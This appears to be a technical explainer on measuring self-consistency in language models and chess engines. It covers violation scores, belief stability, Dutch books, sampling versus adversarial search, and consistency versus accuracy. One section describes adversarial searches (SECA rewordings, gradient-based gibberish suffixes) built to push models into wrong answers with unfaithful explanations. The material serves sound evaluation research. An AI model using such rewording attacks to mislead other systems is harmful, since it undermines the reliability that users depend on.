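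The high scores may come mostly from pairs on which the model contradicts itself when the two items are swapped, rather than from circles. A model that answers "before" to every question does this on every pair and scores 100%. The score combines these contradictions with real circles, so the tester should report the share of contradictory pairs separately.

The published figures are also upper limits, because Lin and colleagues used a quick approximation that can miss the order with the fewest backward arrows. They did so because finding that order is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large set. For 20 items, though, they could have found the exact minimum in seconds with a standard method that examines only about a million subsets.

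As a check, they also placed the items on a line and moved them step by step to reduce the number and size of the violated comparisons. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, but this doesn't show that either method found the minimum. The second method gave one model a score of 112% on the recent figures, which can't be the minimum because reversing that order would have given 88%. Since every order gives an upper limit on the minimum, a tester with two results for the same answers should report the lower one.

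Some of the other results are error rates rather than consistency scores. When the prompt contained facts that determined every answer, such as the coordinates of places on a fictional map or the basic relationships in a family tree, Lin and colleagues counted the wrong answers. They call this inconsistency too, but measuring it requires an answer key, and the two measures can differ greatly. Many of the models made mistakes with negative longitudes, and a model that reversed east and west for every pair of cities would get every answer wrong and still have an inconsistency score of 0%.

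### Graded belief stability

The scores so far describe the whole set. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead scores each belief by how well it holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

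They define the **graded belief stability** of a believed claim P as

γ(P) = share of the other claims x that the model doesn't reject for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 50 other claims that the model doesn't reject, and Pr(P | x) is above t for 44 of them, P's stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a probe that classifies a statement as true, false or neither. For Pr(P | x), they applied it to the sentence "Given x, P". They set t at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe had classified as true. They ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using claims about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The typical average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines.

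A belief's stability partly reflects how probable it is to begin with, so one study paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. The researchers asked each model whether each claim was true, then challenged its answer three times. They measured the average change, up or down, in the probability of the model's original answer from one turn to the next. This change was larger on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

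The evidence for single models is much weaker. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The median difference in movement was between 1 and 3 percentage points, depending on the subject. Movement also counts increases in confidence, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives in.

The scores also depend on the estimator and the probe. A second way of estimating Pr(P | x) ranked the beliefs similarly but pushed the scores towards 1, and one of the alternative probes gave less consistent results. Dies and colleagues advise against comparing absolute values across estimators and probes. The threshold is a minimum, so a single borderline belief can lower it and make every other belief look more stable.

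Stability also cannot replace a violation score. A model that holds a false belief against all counterevidence has a very stable belief, and Dies and colleagues say that stability is not something to maximise.

### Sure losses

For probabilities, the set-level score comes from betting, as with a claim and its negation. If a model gives 90% to each of the three claims about Ann, Ben and Carl, buying a $1 ticket on each at these prices costs $2.70. At most two tickets can pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose at least 70 cents. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is a **Dutch book**. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses this to measure the coherence of forecasts without an answer key. The size of the loss depends on the stakes, so the tester has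 to fix them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats the forecasts as the prices of an automated trader, which move as others buy, and measures the largest profit that someone could guarantee by trading against it. A set of forecasts fails if this profit is at least 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.50 for a claim and 0.54 for its negation allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.002, so they pass. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.05 also sum to 1.04, but they allow a profit of about 0.016, so they fail.

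### What else moves the score

Large sets are almost never fully consistent. If each link has an independent 1% chance of being violated, a set with 100 links contains at least one violation 63% of the time, and a set with 1,000 links nearly always does. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) makes the same point about sets of statements as they grow. Labeling a whole set consistent or inconsistent is therefore useful only for small sets.

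Dividing the fewest changes by the number of answers adjusts for size but not for how densely the answers are linked. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If there are no links between answers, none have to change. If the links are so dense that only the correct answers satisfy them all, all 20 wrong answers have to change. Adding a valid link can raise the score but never lower it, so a tester who includes more links can find the same model less consistent.

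The *BeliefBank* experiment shows this effect. Its solver could find more of Macaw's errors when it had more answers to compare. The solver had raised F1 by 3 points after the first of ten batches of questions and by more than 16 after the last, although Macaw's own answers were equally accurate throughout.

The density of links also affects which beliefs the solver rejects. If a true belief implies many other claims and the model wrongly rejects a few of them, keeping the belief breaks several links, so rejecting it may give a lower total penalty. Mitchell and colleagues corrected for this by favouring revisions that accept both the belief and what it implies, which consistently improved their results.

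Inferred links include the classifier's errors. Among 200 answers there are 19,900 pairs, so a classifier that wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them adds about 199 false links. In the weighted version, a false link can raise the lowest total penalty by no more than its own weight, because the solver can always break it. If a false rule may not be broken, its effect has no such limit, and it can force many changes. The choice of classifier also affected ConCoRD's F1 for the larger Macaw model, which ranged from 89.2% to 93.1% across three classifiers.

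A classifier that compares two statements at a time also has the problem described at the start of this section. It can connect "a sparrow is a bird" to "a sparrow has feet" only by supplying the fact that birds have feet, which the tested model may not believe. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) avoids this by asking a judge whether whole groups of claims are consistent and using the earlier verdicts to choose each new group. This can reveal conflicts that no set of pairwise links can represent, but the result depends on how well the judge handles groups.

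Thirty yes/no answers have about a billion possible revisions, but modern solvers rule out most of them without checking each one. Huntsman and Thomas could solve all of their own problems exactly. If a solver has to stop early, the tester can still report a range for the minimum number of changes needed. The best repair found gives an upper limit. Conflicts that share no answers give a lower limit, because each needs at least one change. If the best repair makes seven changes and the tester finds seven such conflicts, the minimum is exactly seven.

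Scores from different belief graphs can't be compared directly. *BeliefBank* and a paper by Mitchell and colleagues both tested a large version of Macaw on nominally the same dataset, using the same definition of consistency, but the first reported 72.5% for the model's unrepaired answers and the second reported 83.5%. The papers also give different sizes for the dataset, 2,612 constraints in one and 4,060 in the other, and may have worded the questions differently.

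To compare models, the tester should therefore give them the same questions and the same links, and report the number of answers, links and changes. Links shouldn't be inferred from each model's own answers, because every model would then get a different graph. If the graphs have to differ, the tester can create a baseline by shuffling a model's yes and no answers among the claims many times and calculating how many changes the shuffled sets need. A model that needs 12 changes where shuffled answers need 60 has done much better than one that needs 12 where they need 15. A model that always answers yes does no better than its baseline, since shuffling doesn't change its answers. The baseline adjusts for the number of links and the share of yes answers, but not for differences in question difficulty.

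## Random sampling or a search for contradictions

Testers can draw questions at random from some population, such as last month's customer queries, to estimate how often the model contradicts itself on queries of that kind. They can instead search for contradictions, trying one question after another and following up the promising ones, to learn whether someone with the same time and tools can make the model contradict itself.

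Random sampling and a search for contradictions can give very different results for the same model. Suppose each rewording of a question has a 2% chance of reversing the model's answer. A random test with one rewording per question will give a reversal rate of about 2%. A searcher who tries 100 independent rewordings of a single question will find at least one reversal 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

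Calculating the 2% from the 87% requires knowing that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. A good search meets neither condition, because the searcher deliberately uses each result to choose the next attempt. A failed search doesn't show that the rate is low, since the searcher may have looked in the wrong place.

### Sampling and searching in chess

Fluri and colleagues tried both methods on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays chess far better than any human. The engine rates a position from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins). Nobody can check such a rating directly, but the rules of chess make some positions equivalent, so their ratings should match. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it should not change the rating. Swapping the two sides should never change it. When a player has only one legal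 move, that player's evaluation should be the same before and after the move.

The chess engine Leela rated 400,000 positions from master-level games, then rated them again with the sides swapped. The two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Leela also rated 200,000 random boards without pawns, along with seven rotations and reflections of each. The largest difference in ratings exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the boards and 0.5 for 0.09%. In one master-level game, Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Using eight times as many search steps per position made failures of this last kind only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

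They then replaced random sampling with a genetic search. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was rotated by 180°. It kept high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random changes and repeated this for up to 20 generations. It kept restarting with new boards until it had examined 50,000. The table compares three runs of the search with a random sample of 50,000 boards.

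| Difference in rating | Random boards | Search, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the search found up to nine times more failures, a figure that comes from differences above 0.75 in the first run. But the search found fewer small differences than random sampling did, probably because each random board had seven chances to show a difference, while the search tested only the 180° rotation. If so, the comparison also understates the search's advantage in finding large differences.

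The factor of nine is very uncertain, because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five boards. The search breeds new boards from old ones, so some of the roughly 45 boards from the first run may be near copies of each other rather than independent discoveries. The percentages in the search columns describe only the boards that the algorithm visited. More generations or a different way of mutating boards would change these percentages even if Leela stayed the same.

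### Forecasts and legal decisions

The other experiments by Fluri and colleagues used language models that are now outdated. To test forecasting, they gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 a fixed set of 380 questions in 1,220 variants, without searching for contradictions. The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
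|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and totals that can only move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues take GPT-4's poor result on this check as a sign that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the result is partly due to their scoring formula, which takes the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. The Bayes figures are therefore hard to compare with those from other checks, but GPT-4 still improved little on GPT-3.5-turbo under the same formula.

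The paraphrase score is itself the result of a small search, because it records the largest gap among four wordings. It would be higher with ten. To find out how much of it was noise, Fluri and colleagues sent GPT-3.5-turbo the same wording four times and again took the largest gap. That gap exceeded 0.2 for about 6% of questions, compared with about 30% for four different wordings, so randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. This is the right control because both scores take the largest gap among four answers.

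In the legal experiments, a classifier based on BERT predicted from the facts of a case whether there had been a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact at a time and checked the paraphrases by hand. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction rarely changed, and only if it had been close to 50%. When they chose the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions did.

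The targeted test succeeded with three paraphrases per case, while the random test used 30. It needed fewer because the classifier's internal attention weights showed where to look. Someone without access to those weights might need many more attempts to do as well.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects and ten variants of each, five with a slightly better criminal record and five with a slightly worse one. For 78 suspects (5%), at least one decision moved the wrong way, for example from refusing bail to granting it after the record got worse. Only ten of these changes were between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided". Because each suspect had ten variants, the rate per variant must be lower than 5%.

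### When a random sample finds nothing

If a model contradicts itself on a share p of the questions in a population, a random sample of n questions will contain no contradictions with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model contradicts itself on 0.1% of questions, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 questions reveals no contradictions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

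The same formula shows what a perfect score rules out. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 1,000 questions finds no contradictions, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 such questions a day would produce about 300 contradictions daily. Leela did much better when Fluri and colleagues swapped the sides. None of the 400,000 positions showed a difference above 0.75, so the upper bound on the rate of such differences is about 1 in 133,000 for positions of that kind.

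The bound requires independent random draws and a judge that catches every contradiction. If the judge catches only 90% of them, the bound rises to about 3.3/n. If the 1,000 constraints concern only 50 animals and the model gets everything about an animal either right or wrong, there are effectively 50 draws and the bound is about 6%. The formula doesn't apply to a search that finds no contradictions, however many questions the searcher tried, because the searcher didn't draw them at random.

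A few contradictions aren't enough to estimate the rate precisely either. Two contradictions in 1,000 questions suggest a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

### How a search collects false contradictions

A search for contradictions selects the pairs of questions with the largest gaps between answers, and an extreme gap is often partly noise. Suppose a model gives the same probability to both questions in each of 1,000 equivalent pairs, except for random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in the difference. The largest gap will typically be about 17 points. If the tester asks that pair again, the expected signed gap is zero.

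*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be in Chess960, a variant of chess with 960 starting positions. When the engine Stockfish looked ahead 10 half-moves (moves by one player), it rated the most favourable position at +5.89 pawns. None of the top three positions at that depth was still in the top three at 20 half-moves or beyond, and at 40 half-moves the leading positions were all rated close to +0.79. The errors came from shallow analysis rather than random noise, but here too the positions that looked most extreme were mostly those that the engine had misjudged.

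A search for contradictions also turns up invalid constraints and judge errors. Suppose a tester searches 10,000 pairs. Ten are real contradictions that recur every time, and another 1% show a contradiction once, by chance. In addition, 1% of the constraints are invalid, and the model breaks 70% of those. The judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of the pairs.

| Cause | Finds | Left after one rerun | Left after people check them |
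|---|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sampling noise | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid constraint | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Judge error | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Share that is real | 4% | 8% | 91% |

The rerun removes nearly all the noise but leaves the other mistakes, because a bad constraint fails every time and a judge that misreads an answer will probably misread it again. Finding these mistakes requires people to check the constraint and the answers afresh, as in the audit of the constraints. A search that optimises its score can do worse than this example, because it favours questions that exploit weaknesses in the test. If changing the meaning of a question is the easiest way to change the answer, the search will produce questions with changed meanings.

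Only the new answers should count towards the size of a contradiction. The pair was selected partly because its original answers happened to disagree by chance, so including them in the average would overstate the contradiction.

### Searches on newer language models

A 2025 review by Novikova and colleagues listed attacks on consistency as under-researched and noted that very few studies explore how subtle changes to a prompt lead to inconsistent answers. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a search for such changes. They started with 347 multiple-choice exam questions for which all their target models favoured the correct option. One language model proposed rewordings, and the search looked for those that made a chosen wrong option more probable. A stronger model then checked whether each promising rewording kept the original meaning. The search kept the best ones and reworded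 them again.

An attack succeeded if the target picked a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 trials. As a control, Liang and colleagues gave each model 30 trials with the original question.

| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

In the control, which kept the wording the same, Llama-3-3B still failed on almost half of the questions, so its 80% does not by itself show extreme sensitivity to wording. If the chance of failure per trial is the same for every question, 2.2% is enough to produce the control result over 30 trials. The Qwen result is better evidence that wording matters, because that model rarely failed when the same wording was repeated.

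Some of the rewordings were probably invalid. The published scores show essentially no errors of meaning, but they came from the same checker that the search had to satisfy. Two people reviewed a sample of the checker's verdicts and agreed with only 77% and 68% of its decisions that two questions were equivalent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. If the successful attacks on Qwen contained the same share of bad rewordings, the 36.9% would fall to between 25% and 29%, still well above the control.

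A search with more access to the model can still do worse. Liang and colleagues also tried an older method that uses the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input affect the output) to add a string of gibberish to the question. It succeeded on at most 10% of questions, a lower rate than plain repetition, and the checker rejected nearly all its prompts as not equivalent to the original questions.

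They tested small or inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier and left reasoning models for future work. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current frontier models. Tests of those models need the control with unchanged questions and the human review of the rewordings just as much.

### What to report

A claim that "the search broke the model" means little without the conditions. The table gives the details for two of the searches above.

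| | Chess, first run | Rewording, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Boards with eight pieces, no pawns and no castling, rotated by 180° | Rewordings of 347 questions that the model got right |
| Budget | 50,000 boards | 30 trials per question, plus the search for rewordings |
| Access | Leela's ratings | Token probabilities |
| Success | 0.09% of boards, against 0.01% for random boards | 36.9% of questions, against 10.2% for the original wording |
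| Severity | A difference above 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1 | A wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation |
| Confirmation | The rule is exact and the engine almost deterministic | People accepted 68% to 77% of the rewordings that the checker had passed |

The search budget should include every attempt, not just those in the final run. If a tester spends a week adjusting the search until it works, the success rate of the last version makes contradictions look easier to find than they were.

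One success rate for the whole budget also hides how quickly the search succeeded. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, offer a better format, borrowed from medical studies of survival. They challenged correct answers from nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to eight times and recorded the round in which each answer first went wrong. They treated answers that survived all eight rounds as not having failed yet, since a ninth challenge might have worked. If h₁ is the chance of failure in the first round, h₂ the chance in the second for answers that survived the first, and so on, the total share of failures after t rounds is

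1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

If 10% of answers fail in the first round, 5% of the remaining answers fail in the second, and 2% of those still left fail in the third, about 16% fail in total. The challenges followed fixed templates, but the same calculation works for a search that adapts. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts lets readers compare two models at the same number of attempts and see whether more attempts would probably have found more contradictions.

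### Worst cases and ordinary use

The argument for searching is strongest when someone can gain from a contradiction. A lawyer who knows that software will screen a case can redraft the key fact until the prediction changes, which can harm the other side even if changes to randomly chosen facts rarely flip the prediction. Fluri and colleagues add that contradictions in very capable models may become so rare that only a guided search can find them. A confirmed contradiction also proves that the model made an error, however odd the question.

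A fixed random test also becomes less informative once developers tune their models to pass it. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise was only about five questions and may be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement carried over to paraphrases. It is harder to prepare a model for a searcher who can change the kind of question.

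The objection to searching for contradictions is that contrived questions are a poor guide to ordinary use. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, conclude that such testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in the chess engine Stockfish. An earlier study had reported many contradictions, but it relied heavily on random positions, endgames and puzzles, and let Stockfish look ahead only 10 half-moves. Martin and colleagues reproduced its results, then tested one of the symmetries on 21,000 positions from real games, with Stockfish looking ahead 20 half-moves. The violation rate averaged 3.4% across the thresholds they tried, and was close to zero for evaluation differences above 0.3 pawns.

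They also found that a contradiction could depend on the exact search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish searched 20 half-moves deep and gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but 2.17 pawns after they swapped the colours. The two ratings agreed within the tolerance at 19 and 21 half-moves, and at every depth from 25 to 30.

At 10 half-moves, the order in which Stockfish considers moves explained 95% of the differences on random positions. Martin and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because making the order symmetrical would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is a good reason for Stockfish's developers to leave it alone, but when two ratings differed, at least one was still wrong. Such errors matter to anyone who relies on a shallow analysis, and one player Martin's team interviewed said that a popular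 chess site stops at 18 half-moves.

Testers can also exclude cases where a large difference has little practical meaning. Martin and colleagues traced the most extreme differences on random positions to boards where Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version but not in its mirror image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies similar checks to language models, excludes positions with a forced mate from its rotation, mirror, colour-swap and forced-move tests. Excluding these positions makes the remaining scores easier to interpret but removes some real errors, so testers should report the exclusion.

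The tester needs a random sample of ordinary questions to support a claim about ordinary use. If hostile users are likely or a single contradiction would do serious harm, the tester should also search for contradictions, with a budget and access similar to a hostile user's. A search can also improve the random sample by showing which kinds of question need more attention.

Suppose the search finds that contradictions cluster in questions with two negations, which make up 5% of what users ask. The tester then draws 500 of these questions and 500 others at random from the users' questions, and finds contradictions in 8% and 0.2% of them. The overall rate is

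0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.2% ≈ 0.6%

This estimate excludes the contradictions found by the search. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 questions would have included only about 50 with two negations, and probably about four contradictions among those, which is too few to measure the problem well.

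## When consistency and accuracy come apart

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Suppose a tester gives both models the same 100 negation pairs (200 questions) and has an answer key for all of them.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 8 | 12 | 84% | 92% |
| Model B | 68 | 32 | 0 | 84% | 68% |

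Model A looks better without the answer key, but only 87% of its consistent pairs are correct (80 of 92), while all of B's are. Each model made 32 errors. All of B's errors are in contradictory pairs, where the tester can find them without the key. Only 8 of A's errors are in contradictory pairs, and the other 24 are in consistent pairs.

Models A and B are equally accurate before any checks. If an expert then settles every contradictory pair, model B has no errors left after 32 checks, while model A still has 24 errors after 8 checks.

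### What violations guarantee about errors

When a model violates a valid constraint, at least one of the answers involved is wrong. Suppose a test has m constraints, each linking k claims, and no claim appears in more than one constraint. If the model violates V of them, it has made at least V errors among its km answers. Dividing by km gives

e ≥ v / k, or equivalently v ≤ k × e

where e is the error rate and v is the share of all tested constraints that the model violates. For negation pairs, k is 2. Model A's violation rate of 8% therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 4%, well below the true 16%. Model B's 32% guarantees 16%, which is exactly right.

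If constraints share claims, one wrong answer can violate several of them, so the formula overstates the number of guaranteed errors. When no claim appears in more than r constraints, V violations guarantee only that at least V/r answers are wrong. The minimum number of answers that must change to make the whole set consistent is also a lower bound on errors. It is at least as tight as V/r, and often tighter.

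Consistent answers guarantee little accuracy, since a model can be consistent and still get both answers wrong in every negation pair. If exactly one of three labels applies, a model that always accepts the same wrong label and rejects the other two is consistent. It judges a third of the statements correctly, because it rejects the other wrong label, but it never identifies the right one.

High accuracy does force a model to be consistent on the same questions. Since v can't exceed 2e on negation pairs, a model with 95% accuracy must be consistent on at least 90% of them. At 84% accuracy the minimum is 68%, so model B is as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0% to 100%. Some of the correlation between accuracy and consistency across models therefore follows from this bound.

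### Where the two kinds of model come from

If a model with 84% accuracy made its errors independently, it would be consistent on about 73% of negation pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Model A's errors come in pairs much more often than independent errors would, which suggests that one cause produced both errors in a pair.

A model may be consistent but inaccurate because it has a misconception. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will affirm this, reject the negation and place the capital in New South Wales. The model may also be giving a default answer. The ParaRel baseline that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

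A stable persona can have the same effect. After a model makes a false claim, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* asks a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim. A judge labels the answer consistent if it fits the claim and inconsistent if it contradicts it. A model that stays in character and answers falsely again is therefore labeled consistent, while one that drops the character and tells the truth is labeled inconsistent.

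Accurate but inconsistent answers can arise when a model has memorised a benchmark question but can't answer a variant of it. For one test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. They had the model rewrite each question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the new version. GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only about 30% of the time (converted back from its chance-adjusted score), while guessing among five options would give 20%. Some of these failures may have come from the rewriting, because if a new question still listed a correct option, the model was right to choose it.

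### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students each wrote their own prompts and used them to draw 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Half of the data comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, and half from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

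An entry in Ding's data is one student's 50 answers to one question. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries. Ding calls it a frontier model, but it dates from April 2025. The table compares it with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. The third row is calculated from the other three.

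| GPQA entries | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Majority right, where agreement was at least 80% | 64% | 52% |
| Majority right, where agreement was lower | about 32% | about 35% |
| Majority right overall | 52% | 48% |

For both models, answers with high agreement are more likely to be right. GPT-4.1's answers agree with each other more often, but they are no more accurate than the other model's. In a smaller rerun with 48 questions, one prompt and a recorded model version, the two models had equal accuracy and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement. Ding saw a similar pattern in the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher agreement than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly less accurate, by only two questions out of 48.

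Across the GPT-4.1 models and prompts in the main data, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 (GPT-4.1 on GPQA) to 0.59.

Many of the wrong answers recurred when a different student asked the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked, although on average only 2.5 students asked each question with a given model and prompt. A majority vote can't correct these errors because the wrong answer is the majority answer.

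Ding found two possible sources of this agreement. One is the position of the options. After the options were shuffled, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept its content for only 56% of the questions, so part of its agreement depended on the option's letter. The other is misconceptions that models from different companies share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. Some of these shared errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key, since Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled.

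Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to see whether agreement on wrong answers needs a special explanation. If a model picks a certain wrong option 85% of the time, about 85% of its samples will give that answer, whether 50 or 500 are drawn. Zhang and colleagues estimated the model's preferences on each question from the other students' runs and simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulated votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on wrong answers on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME.

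The rest could come from preferences that differed between runs, perhaps because each student wrote a different prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models themselves with a fixed procedure, simple preferences explained nearly all the agreement. They point out that this comparison changes both the models and the procedure, so it can't show that GPT-4.1 behaves differently from the others. Repeating a question more times measures the model's preference more precisely but doesn't test whether the preferred answer is true.

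### Answers that survive a change of context

A change of context can unsettle an answer that repetition doesn't. *Is This Your Final Answer?* put a sentence on a related topic in front of each question, chosen so that it gave no information about the answer. For example, a remark about tourists at an ancient castle preceded a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The researchers sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. Their score, called C3 (cross-contextual consistency), is

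C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

scaled so that the distance lies between 0 and 1. They tested 16 models on six benchmarks and 10 more on one of them. The table shows how well C3 and plain agreement between repeats distinguish right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 16 models. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

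| Benchmark | Repeats | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Facts in long texts (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (from MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.597 |

C3 did better than the other measure on every benchmark, though usually not by much. On the statistics questions, neither measure was much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers found a cluster of statistics questions that models got wrong whatever the context, which probably explains part of this result.

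Because of how C3 is defined, even a model that guesses among the same options in the same proportions, with or without the extra sentence, has a distance of zero and a perfect score. Interpreting the score therefore also requires looking at the spread of the answers.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The size of the fall depends on the kind and amount of misleading context. In their main experiments, which added one piece at a time, the same model usually kept well over half of its correct answers.

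They then tried to predict which correct answers would survive, using questions about related facts. If the target question asks which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the related questions might ask about his career. Their neighbour-consistency score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the m related questions. If the target answer is always right and three related answers are right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, S is about 0.69.

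Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% of answers by this score. All the answers had been perfectly stable and correct without interference. The table shows how far accuracy fell when other agents supplied misleading information.

| Model | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 18.7% | 28.3% |

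So the score separates robust answers from fragile ones, although they all scored the same on repetition. But it measures knowledge of the surrounding subject rather than consistency. Every term in the formula is a share of correct answers, so computing the score requires an answer key, and a model with a coherent but false picture of the subject scores near zero. A single related question that the model never answers correctly makes the score exactly zero.

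A changed answer isn't always a fault in this experiment either. Disagreement from several apparently informed agents is some evidence against an answer, and even a rational respondent might change it. The sentences in the C3 experiment contained no such evidence, so they are a fairer test of consistency.

A training experiment by Xu and colleagues shows most directly that models with similar accuracy can differ in stability. They taught a model 100 facts it hadn't known. One version learned from rewordings of the questions and answers, while another also learned to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. The two versions reached 92.4% and 93.0% accuracy on the new facts, but under misleading context their accuracy averaged 30.9% and 60.6%, respectively.

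### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig found the opposite relationship to C3's. They ran their 12 tests, in which a model judges its own writing, on ten models and 491 concepts. In a case study, they compared each model's scores on 49 medical concepts with how often it repeated physician-confirmed mistakes. In one such mistake, a patient with heart disease mentions chest tightness, and the model discusses anxiety first and gives emergency advice only conditionally.

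The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. The regression coefficient was 1.116. By that estimate, if one model repeats 65% of the mistakes, a model whose consistency is 0.2 higher (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) will repeat about 70%.

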